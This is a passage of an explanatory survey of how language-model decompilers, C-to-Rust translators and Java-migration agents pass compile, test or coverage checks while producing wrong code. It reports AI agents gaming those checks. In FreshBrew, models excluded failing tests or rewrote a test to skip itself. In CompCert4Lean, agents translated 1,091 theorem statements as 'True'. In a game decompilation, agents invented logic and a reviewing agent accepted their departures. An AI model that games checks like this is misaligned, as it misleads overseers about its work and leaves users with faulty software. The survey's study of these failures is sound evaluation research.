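| SLaDe | Assembly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLM4Decompile was the only rewriting system that raised the compile rate, from Ghidra's 75% to 90%. But the share of functions that matched the original fell from 74% to 62%. None of the rewriting systems matched more functions than the decompiler it started from.

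Ghidra and LLM4Decompile worked on the same functions, so their results can be paired:

| | LLM4Decompile matches | LLM4Decompile does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra matches | 137 | 77 |
| Ghidra does not match | 42 | 35 |

LLM4Decompile broke 77 functions that Ghidra had got right and fixed 42 that Ghidra had got wrong or that didn't compile. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.002. With the paired formula used earlier for DTV, the 95% interval for the change runs from −19.2 to −4.8 points. Unlike in the DTV experiment, the loss is probably not due to chance.

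The 77 regressions are 36% of the functions that Ghidra got right. Most of the wrong code ran without crashing. LLM4Decompile's compile rate exceeded its match rate by 28 percentage points, of which 23 came from changed results and five from new crashes.

### A gain on vulnerable functions, with missing crashes

Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with publicly disclosed security flaws from 94 open-source projects. These functions use many types specific to their projects, and only 30% of Ghidra's versions compiled. LLM4Decompile raised this to 64%, and here the share that matched the original rose too, from 27% to 38%.

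The different result makes sense if compiling was the main obstacle. Ghidra's output already matched on 74% of the GitHub functions, so rewriting it could break many functions and fix few. On the vulnerable functions, 73% of Ghidra's versions didn't match, so LLM4Decompile could fix a much larger share. Liu and colleagues don't give a paired table for the vulnerable functions, so it is unknown how many LLM4Decompile broke while achieving its net gain.

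The gain came with a serious problem for security work. Each of these functions has at least one input that triggers its flaw and makes the original crash. For 25 of the 287 functions (8.7%, 95% interval 6.0% to 12.5%), LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on that input. This never happened with Ghidra. GLM-5.2 decompiled 66 functions directly from assembly into code that compiled, and 11 of those versions no longer crashed on the input that crashed the original.

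A flaw in the original program can disappear from the decompiled code if the model changes the width of a number, alters a constant or adds a check. An analyst who tries a known attack on the decompiled code would then see the attack fail and might conclude that the original program is safe.

### Errors that the supplied tests missed

Developers usually judge LLM-based decompilers on benchmarks that come with their own tests. Liu and colleagues ran both the supplied tests and their own fuzzed inputs on three such benchmarks. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one fuzzed input. This rate was highest for Nova on HumanEval, at 13%. Of all the functions that differed, 77% returned or wrote something different without crashing.

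The overall rate is close to the 4.5% that Hu and colleagues found with symbolic comparison in a different system. Both are lower bounds.

The fuzzed inputs missed errors too. Among 15,379 functions that Liu and colleagues scored with both methods, 3.9% passed the supplied tests but differed on the fuzzed inputs, while 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched on every fuzzed input. When both kinds of test are available, using both therefore catches more errors than using either alone.

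The 4.9% error rate covers only functions that had already passed tests, which remove most of the faulty ones, so it is not directly comparable with LLM4Decompile's 28 points on GitHub. The GitHub functions came without tests of their own, as functions in real projects often do.

### Guesses in place of visible gaps

Hex-Rays might write `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means the four-byte value stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`. A programmer would write something like `order->total`, but the machine code contains neither the field's name nor its exact type. A model that rewrites the expression has to supply both. If it guesses the type wrongly, the code can still compile but behave incorrectly.

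Liu and colleagues looked for fields, types and function calls whose names appeared in neither the original source nor the conventional decompiler's output. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such a name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. For the vulnerable functions, the figures were 59% and 31%.

In a manual check of 60 outputs flagged for invented names, only 12% of the flagged names referred to something that didn't exist in the original. The rest were new names or substitutes for something real, such as a standard library function called where the project used its own.

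The difference between 53% and 20% also shows only an association between invented names and errors. A function with complicated data structures gives the model more to invent and is harder to decompile correctly anyway. The pattern held among functions of similar length, but Liu and colleagues say that difficulty and the number of types may still contribute, so they don't claim that the names cause the errors.

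DeGPT's results fit their explanation. DeGPT edits Ghidra's output in place. It removed only 16% of the placeholders, whereas LLM4Decompile removed 98%. It also introduced almost no new names, and only 5% of its GitHub functions compiled but differed from the original. Unlike LLM4Decompile, however, it did not raise the compile rate above Ghidra's.

### What the decompilers were trained to do

LLM4Decompile did not get its high compile rate from a reward for compiling. Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4Decompile*, describe training it to imitate the original source code. For each function, training minimised

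```
loss = − sum of log P(next source token | input, earlier source tokens)
```

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token the original programmer wrote. It has no term for whether the code compiles or behaves correctly. A wrong constant changes only one token out of perhaps hundreds, but it can make the whole function wrong. The model's output probably compiles more often because the model learned to imitate code that compiles.

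The comparison with Ghidra therefore shows that compile rate and correctness can move in opposite directions. Unlike the experiments with compile-only rewards, it doesn't show that optimising for compilation caused the loss of correctness.

SK2Decompile is a better case for studying the reward, because its first model was trained with a reward that was positive only if the code compiled, with extra credit for matching placeholders. Tan, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of functions that passed the tests from 62.6% to 68.8% on HumanEval and from 47.3% to 57.1% on MBPP.

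Yet SK2Decompile's output compiled for only 41% of the GitHub functions, about half of Hex-Rays' rate. This may be because the compiler received a header with the right declarations during training, so the model got less practice at supplying them itself. Benchmark functions also use few project-specific types, so there are fewer for the model to guess wrong.

AutoDecompiler did even worse on GitHub, although its reward also covered execution and tests. The test set-up may partly explain this. Liu, Raff and Micinski found that AutoDecompiler passed the supplied tests on only 1% of HumanEval functions, but its developers, Liu, Sun and colleagues, had reported that it outperformed other specialised models on the same benchmark.

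Scores for the same system can vary greatly between papers. LLM4Decompile passed the tests on 85% of HumanEval functions in the re-test but 42% in the SK2Decompile paper, which averaged over four levels of compiler optimisation. The ranking of the systems is therefore less reliable than the comparison between LLM4Decompile and Ghidra, which were tested on the same functions and inputs.

Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez (2026), in *Does Representation Matter?*, separated the two measures without training any models. They gave five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 the same 306 functions in different forms, from plain disassembly to a structured, C-like description produced by the program Binary Ninja. Each model decompiled every version ten times.

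With disassembly, 89.4% of GPT-4o mini's outputs compiled, and 15.3% of those passed every test. With the structured description, 71.6% compiled, but 45.8% of those passed. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all outputs that passed, which rose from about 14% to 33%. Choosing the input by compile rate would therefore have produced less than half as many working functions. The larger models gained little or nothing from the structured description.

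### Eleven C-to-Rust translators and their checks

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use a language model to translate C into Rust and report a success rate from an automatic check. Hassnain could run the original C and the translated Rust released for eleven of them, and all eleven releases contained defective translations.

Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 produced wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 others, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C program. The last defect came from shifting a negative number.

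The systems' own checks went beyond compiling the code, but they still accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with errors on ordinary inputs. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that exposes the defect.

### A hexagonal number that came out square

Of the accepted translations, 48 came from VERT. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, offered readable Rust with "formal guarantees of correctness".

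VERT converts the original program into WebAssembly, a low-level format designed for web browsers, and then uses fixed rules to turn that into Rust. This Rust code is almost unreadable but serves as a trusted reference. A language model writes a readable version, and VERT compares the two.

It runs both versions on random inputs with a fuzzing tool, then checks them with Kani, a model checker that uses symbolic execution up to a limit on how often loops repeat. Yang and colleagues reported that 54% of 1,394 translations made with Claude 2 passed the random tests and 42% passed the model checker.

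Hassnain tested 305 of VERT's functions and found defects in 48. According to VERT's records, all 48 had passed the random tests and 21 had also passed the model checker. One of those 21 calculates hexagonal numbers:

```
// C
int f_gold(int n) { return n * (2 * n - 1); }

// Rust
fn f_gold(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n { result += i * 2 - 1; }
    result
}
```

Hexagonal numbers are the running totals of 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. The Rust version adds 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on instead, so it produces the square numbers.

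| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 276 |
| Rust | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

VERT's verification code ran the Rust translation on 12 and the reference on 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compares the results. If it had, it would have compared the translation's 144 with the reference's 0 or 1 and rejected the translation, but it would also have rejected a correct one, which returns 276 for 12. Running both versions on 0 and 1 would have missed the defect, because the smallest input on which they differ is 2.

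VERT recorded 90 passes for this kind of model checking, but none of those runs reached the comparison. The released command for the random tests replays only saved inputs, and only two of the 506 benchmark programs came with any. The records don't show whether the developers originally used a mode that generates new inputs, so the random tests behind the published 54% may have been better than the released ones.

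### Checks that ignored part of the evidence

His2Trans translated a C function, `buffer_append_n`, that adds a given number of characters to a piece of text. The Rust version ignores the number. Given "hello" and a length of 1, it adds all five characters. The length parameter is named `_len`, and a leading underscore turns off Rust's warning about unused parameters, so the compiler did not flag the problem. His2Trans tested the library with 14 tests of its own, none of which calls this function. The project's original test for the function fails on the Rust version.

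In three other cases, the check ran an input that exposes a defect but examined only part of the result. SACTOR's translation of a poker program contains a placeholder function that returns "true" for every card. The test program printed a failure message but exited with code 0, which conventionally means success, and SACTOR checked only the exit code.

RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every compressed file, so the ordinary decompressor rejects its output. RustMap's check used a recovery tool to salvage the data from each file before comparing the contents, which then matched.

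C2SaferRust takes working code from c2rust, the rule-based translator, and uses a language model to make it safer, which is where its defects were introduced. In its version of the Unix tool `tail`, the command `tail -c 3` prints the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes. The model stored the bytes-or-lines setting in a new local variable, while the rest of the program reads the old global one. The code still compiles because declaring a local variable is legal.

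Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, measured this kind of loss on a larger scale. On one set of 85 small test cases, every translation from both c2rust and C2SaferRust compiled. All 85 c2rust translations passed the tests, but only 68 of the C2SaferRust translations did. Since the starting code had passed every test, all 17 failures are semantic regressions, which the compile rate does not measure.

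The usual cause was a change to a function's interface. C2SaferRust replaced C-style pointers in the function's parameters with safer Rust types, so the test software, built for the C interface, could no longer link to the function. The new code may be fine for someone moving the whole program to Rust. Schesch and Ernst also had to repair part of C2SaferRust to run it, and they developed a competing translator, ACTOR, so an independent repeat would be useful.

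### Which differences counted, and who decided

Hassnain started with 180 candidate defects and excluded 20. Twelve appeared only when the C program's behaviour was undefined or the input broke a documented condition. Three fell under narrower rules, for instance about values the C standard leaves unspecified. Four were hangs or build failures, and Hassnain could not confirm a cause for the remaining one. Hassnain wrote the narrower rules after seeing the cases they cover, which leaves room for bias, but they affect only three candidates.

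An AI assistant, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, did much of the sorting. It grouped the differences by cause, classified the defects and proposed which to exclude. Hassnain then labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's answers. Hassnain and the assistant agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample and on the class of eight of them, but disagreed about whether to count two of the 12 cases. One of those disagreements revealed a real defect that the rules had wrongly excluded.

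Twelve cases are too few to estimate the assistant's reliability precisely. If they are treated as a simple random sample, two disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 48%. The differences themselves don't depend on the assistant's labels, because fixed scripts generated nearly all the inputs and anyone can rerun the programs. The total of 160 is less certain because it depends on how the assistant grouped the differences and which ones it excluded.

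### Why the counts are not error rates

The table shows the eight systems for which Hassnain's paper gives the share of planted bugs that the test harness caught.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by own check | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | at least 78% (integers), 60% (arrays) |
| FLOURINE | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% (integers) |
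| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 programs | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | no record | 91% |

The re-tests cover only the translations that each team released and Hassnain could run, so they don't support an overall error rate for any tool. SACTOR's developers did not release the translations behind their main results. PtrTrans's developers released one of 16 projects, so a defect rate of "100%" would describe a single library. The translations also differ in size, and a complete Unix tool has far more places for a mistake than a one-line function.

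The number of defects isn't an error rate either, because Hassnain counts each faulty mechanism once, however many inputs it affects. The `tail` defect affects every use of a common option, but it counts the same as each ACTOR defect that affects only input such as " 12", where C skips the space before the number and Rust's usual method rejects the input.

The harnesses also differ in how well they catch bugs. For C2SaferRust, Hassnain planted bugs in the c2rust code that the translator starts from. The harness caught only a fifth of them, so C2SaferRust's programs could easily contain more undiscovered defects.

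The defect counts can't be used to rank the systems, as ACTOR's results show. ACTOR had the most defects, 57, about half of which concern how a program reads numbers. Yet Schesch and Ernst report that when a team from DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried six new translators on the software library libgit2, only ACTOR came close to a correct result. In Schesch and Ernst's own tests, ACTOR passed 325 of 338 cases with one of its agents, though they call those tests an "imperfect proxy" for correctness.

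### Hassnain's four recommendations

Hassnain first recommends comparing every output with the original's on inputs that the repair loop never used. Only six of the 34 surveyed systems reported any such results. Where the released files record the inputs, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations appear only on inputs that the check had not run. Complete comparisons did work on the inputs they covered. For example, ACTOR's recorded inputs exposed defects only in translations that it had already rejected.

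Developers who use a verifier should also make sure it reaches its assertion, the line that compares the two results. VERT's verifier never reached that line.

The third recommendation is to release exactly the code that the check accepted. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six defective files that Hassnain found, but the published collection contained the first attempt from those experiments instead of the accepted one. The same mix-up affected 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested.

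Finally, developers should report how they tested the check itself, for example by planting bugs. Of the 34 systems, only Heimdall, which translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, came with such a test. Its check analyses programs symbolically instead of running them on inputs, so none of the 34 combined a tested check with results on held-out inputs.

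## Reports from real migrations and build repair

Hassnain's recommendations assume that developers have an original program to compare with. A developer who breaks a build halfway through an edit has no such program, because the broken version can't run and the last working version lacks the new feature. They can judge a machine-suggested fix only by tests, code review and what happens after release.

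### Google's fixes for broken builds

*Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a model that suggests fixes for broken builds to Google's developers. Google keeps a snapshot of the code each time a developer saves a file, and a log of every build. From these records, the researchers could find when a build broke, when it worked again, and what the developer had changed in between. They trained the model to predict that change from the broken code and its error messages.

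The model learned by imitation, with no reward for compiling. But each example ended with a successful build, so the training data could have included fixes where a developer got past an error by commenting out a line. Google filters the suggestions with rules against common quality and security problems. The developer previews each fix and can reject it, and the finished change still goes through the usual tests and code review.

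In an 11-week trial, Google gave a random half of its developers access to the model's repairs. Those developers submitted about 2% more changes per week than the other half and spent about 2% less time coding each one. To look for harm, Johnston and Tang measured how often developers rolled back submitted changes and how often changes caused new failures in sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory corruption while a program runs. They detected no difference between changes written with the model's repairs and changes written without them.

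Developers chose which suggestions to accept, so this comparison was not randomised, even though the trial was. A change that breaks the build may also be riskier than average to begin with. Johnston and Tang give no rates or confidence intervals, so it is unclear how large an increase in harm they could have detected.

Comparing the two random groups would avoid this bias but would need far more data. If developers normally roll back 1% of changes, and 5% of the changes in the group with access contain a repair that doubles that risk, the group's rollback rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%. Detecting that increase with 80% probability would require about 640,000 changes per group. Comparing changes with and without repairs directly would require only about 2,300 of each, but the result would be reliable only if the changes were otherwise alike.

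Both measures also miss errors that cause no obvious failure. A function that rounds −2.5 in the wrong direction doesn't corrupt memory, and developers won't roll it back until they notice the mistake.

### Java upgrades and disappearing tests

A Java upgrade starts from a program that works and often has tests. In *MigrationBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to move 300 open-source projects from Java 8 to Java 17. They told it to get each project to pass `mvn clean verify`, which builds the project and runs its tests.

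When the researchers required only that the code compile, the agent succeeded on 97.67% of the projects. When they also required the tests to pass, it succeeded on 71.67%, or 78 fewer projects. Some of those 78 may still behave correctly, because a test can also fail when a testing library doesn't support the new Java version.

An agent can make a failing test go away by deleting it, so Liu and colleagues require the migrated project to have the same test method names as the original and to run at least as many test cases. They also check the version number in the compiled files to see whether the agent has moved the project to Java 17.

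These rules keep the tests in place, but the tests may cover very little of the code. Half of the 300 projects have eight test cases or fewer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for a line no test runs, their full check is equivalent to compiling.

In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) addressed this by choosing 228 projects whose tests run at least half of the code. A migration succeeds only if the project compiles, the original tests pass, and line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) falls by no more than five percentage points. The table shows selected results for Java 17. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

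| Tool | Compiles | Passes tests | Passes tests and keeps coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite (fixed rules) | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

About one in six of Gemini's migrations that passed the tests failed the coverage rule, as did one in four of o3-mini's. None of OpenRewrite's did, but only about 16 of its migrations had passed the tests.

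In one project, Gemini changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In the third case, which involved no tampering, the program could not find one of its main business components after o3-mini's migration. The test still passed because the program caught the error and logged it, but the loss of coverage revealed the fault.

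MigrationBench's count of test cases should reveal the excluded tests, but it might miss the test that skips itself, because that test keeps its name and may still count as run.

The coverage rule can also miss deleted code. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and its tests run 6,000 of them. An agent deletes a module of 1,000 lines, 600 of them covered, along with the module's tests. Coverage is then 5,400 out of 9,000 lines, which is still 60%. Deleting a module lowers coverage only if the tests covered it more thoroughly than the rest of the project, a condition May and colleagues leave out when they write that deletion would lower coverage. MigrationBench's list of test names would expose the deletion, so the two benchmarks' safeguards would work better together.

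The five-point limit is also lenient. May and colleagues examined 50 migrations and found that legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while drops of more than five points consistently came from cheating. But many cheating attempts lowered it by less than five points, so the final column probably overstates the number of sound migrations.

### A compiler port checked at nine stages

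Some ports have a reference that allows much stricter checks. CompCert is a C compiler written in Rocq, a language for programs and proofs. It has a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces preserves the meaning of the C program. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved its core to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many coding agents. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, then rebuilt the proofs.

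The builds succeeded during the first phase, but a review against the Rocq source found that the agents had translated 1,091 statements as just `True`. The models trained only on whether Lean accepted their output could earn their reward with the same kind of empty statement, but these agents had been told to translate each statement exactly. The main build file also imported none of the translated modules, so what looked like a build of the whole project had compiled only that file. Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens.

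Eleven broad rounds of review missed a faulty number conversion that turned 1.0 into 0 when the value passed from single precision through double precision to an integer. Agents found the fault while working on the proofs for these conversions, when they proved that the statements about them were false.

The finished proof shows that the new compiler is correct according to its own Lean definitions of C and assembly, which could differ from the original's. Wang and colleagues therefore ran both compilers on 22,062 test records, including random programs, existing test suites and replays of known bugs. The results differed on 37, two of which involved undefined behaviour. In the other 35, the program passed data structures to code built with the GCC compiler, which expects them in a different place.

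The total overstates the number of useful comparisons, because both compilers rejected 1,423 of the records and another 1,097 timed out. For 18,524 records (84%), the two compilers' programs gave the same results and no check reported undefined behaviour.

Matching output can hide a badly translated optimisation. If the new compiler fails to remove a repeated calculation, the compiled program does unnecessary work but prints the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the old and new compilers' internal versions of each program after each of nine successive stages. With optimisation on, the two versions were identical at every stage for all 18,807 programs they could compare.

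They tested this check by planting errors in the compiler. Few of the C-to-Rust teams had tested their own checks this way. The comparison caught every error planted in a compiler stage on at least one program, and always at the right stage. Some errors were hard to trigger. One weakened optimisation showed up on only 27 of 180 programs, so a small test set could easily have missed it.

The nine stages end before the compiler assigns values to the processor's registers, because the new compiler does this differently. After that, the researchers could compare only the final output. The tests also never run the Lean definition of C. If that definition wrongly treated some valid programs as undefined, the proof would guarantee less than the original's, and the tests would not detect the error.

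### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

The web browser Ladybird took a similar approach with the part of its JavaScript engine that translates scripts into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes porting this part from C++ to Rust. The Rust version had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. Kling, the project's founder, directed the coding agents Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts, and they produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks.

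Kling reports no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262, a JavaScript conformance suite, or on 12,461 of the project's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script.

Comparing bytecode covers more than comparing what the scripts do. The same engine runs the bytecode in both cases, so a script with identical bytecode should behave identically whatever data it receives. A mistake can still affect scripts with unusual syntax that appeared in neither the tests nor the websites Kling visited.

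Exact agreement also has the drawback that the Rust code imitates the structure of the C++. Kling plans to simplify it once the team is ready to retire the C++ version, but they will then no longer have that version to compare it with. For now, Ladybird (2026) has made the Rust version the default but kept a switch back to C++ and a mode that runs both and compares them.

### Games rebuilt byte for byte

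Hobbyists who recover the source code of old video games check their work by comparing machine code. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, the goal of matching decompilation is C code that compiles to exactly the bytes of the published game when built with the original compiler and settings. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Willison (2025) quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, as saying this involves the "same registers, delay slots, and instruction order".

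Requiring a byte-for-byte match leaves little room for hidden changes in behaviour because the machine code determines what the game does. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game behaves like the original on every input, including inputs that trigger the original's bugs. A tester doesn't have to choose inputs, and an empty function that compiles fails the comparison at once.

Suppose the original C function halves a signed integer with `n / 2`, and a model writes `n >> 1`, which shifts the bits one place to the right. Division in C rounds towards zero, but on most machines the shift rounds down, so the two give different results for negative odd numbers such as −5. Rust's `/` and Python's `//` differ in the same way. Compilers normally add instructions to make `n / 2` round towards zero, so the compiled bytes differ and the check rejects the model's version without anyone testing −5.

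The check can also reject correct code, for instance because the compiler chose a different register, but these failures are visible. An AI pipeline in gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark, and the other 26% show up as unmatched rather than finished.

A byte-for-byte match doesn't guarantee useful source code. Someone could paste the original instructions into a C file as assembly and get the right bytes without recovering any source code. Lewis therefore also wants the code to look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written. A match guarantees the same behaviour only with the original compiler and settings, so a version for a modern computer needs its own tests.

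*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without an automatic comparison. In the first month, three agents decompiled about 80% of a first-person shooter into C++ while a fourth reviewed their work. The game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. But the agents had used wrong types and data layouts, invented some of the logic and removed other parts. The reviewing agent accepted some departures from the original because the other agents had justified them in comments.

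Heumann attributes this to the lack of a clear definition of correctness. The team had also asked for bug fixes and support for other platforms, so a departure from the original could look intentional. The team later postponed those goals and set out to build an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions now match byte for byte. The check probably helped, but the agents also had more time, so the project can't show how much of the improvement came from the check.

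Even the share of matched code can become a target. The website decomp.dev, which tracked this share for many games, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that AI had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game". The administrator also complained that people were rushing out barely functional ports while others were still decompiling the game. Matching guards against behavioural errors only in the functions that match, and a port released early may depend on many that don't.

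### Which projects get reported, and when errors appear

Teams choose which projects to attempt and which to write about. Kling started with a part of the engine that was fairly self-contained and had extensive tests, and CompCert came with precise definitions and proofs. Most software has much less to check a migration against. Of the 1,214 Java projects whose coverage May and colleagues could measure, only 284 had tests that ran at least half of the code. In the other projects, a migration could introduce errors that nobody would notice or report.

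The ports also lack a control group. Nobody ported Ladybird's engine by hand under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether the agents made more or fewer mistakes than a programmer would have. Google had a control group, but the harm it reported came from a different comparison.

Some errors appear only after the period these reports cover. Kling's account came out in the same month as the Rust code, and Google's trial lasted 11 weeks. If a repair breaks a calculation that matters only on 29 February, it will seem harmless in a trial that ends before then. Even when the error appears later, it won't be included in the rollback rate if developers correct it with a new change instead of withdrawing the old one.
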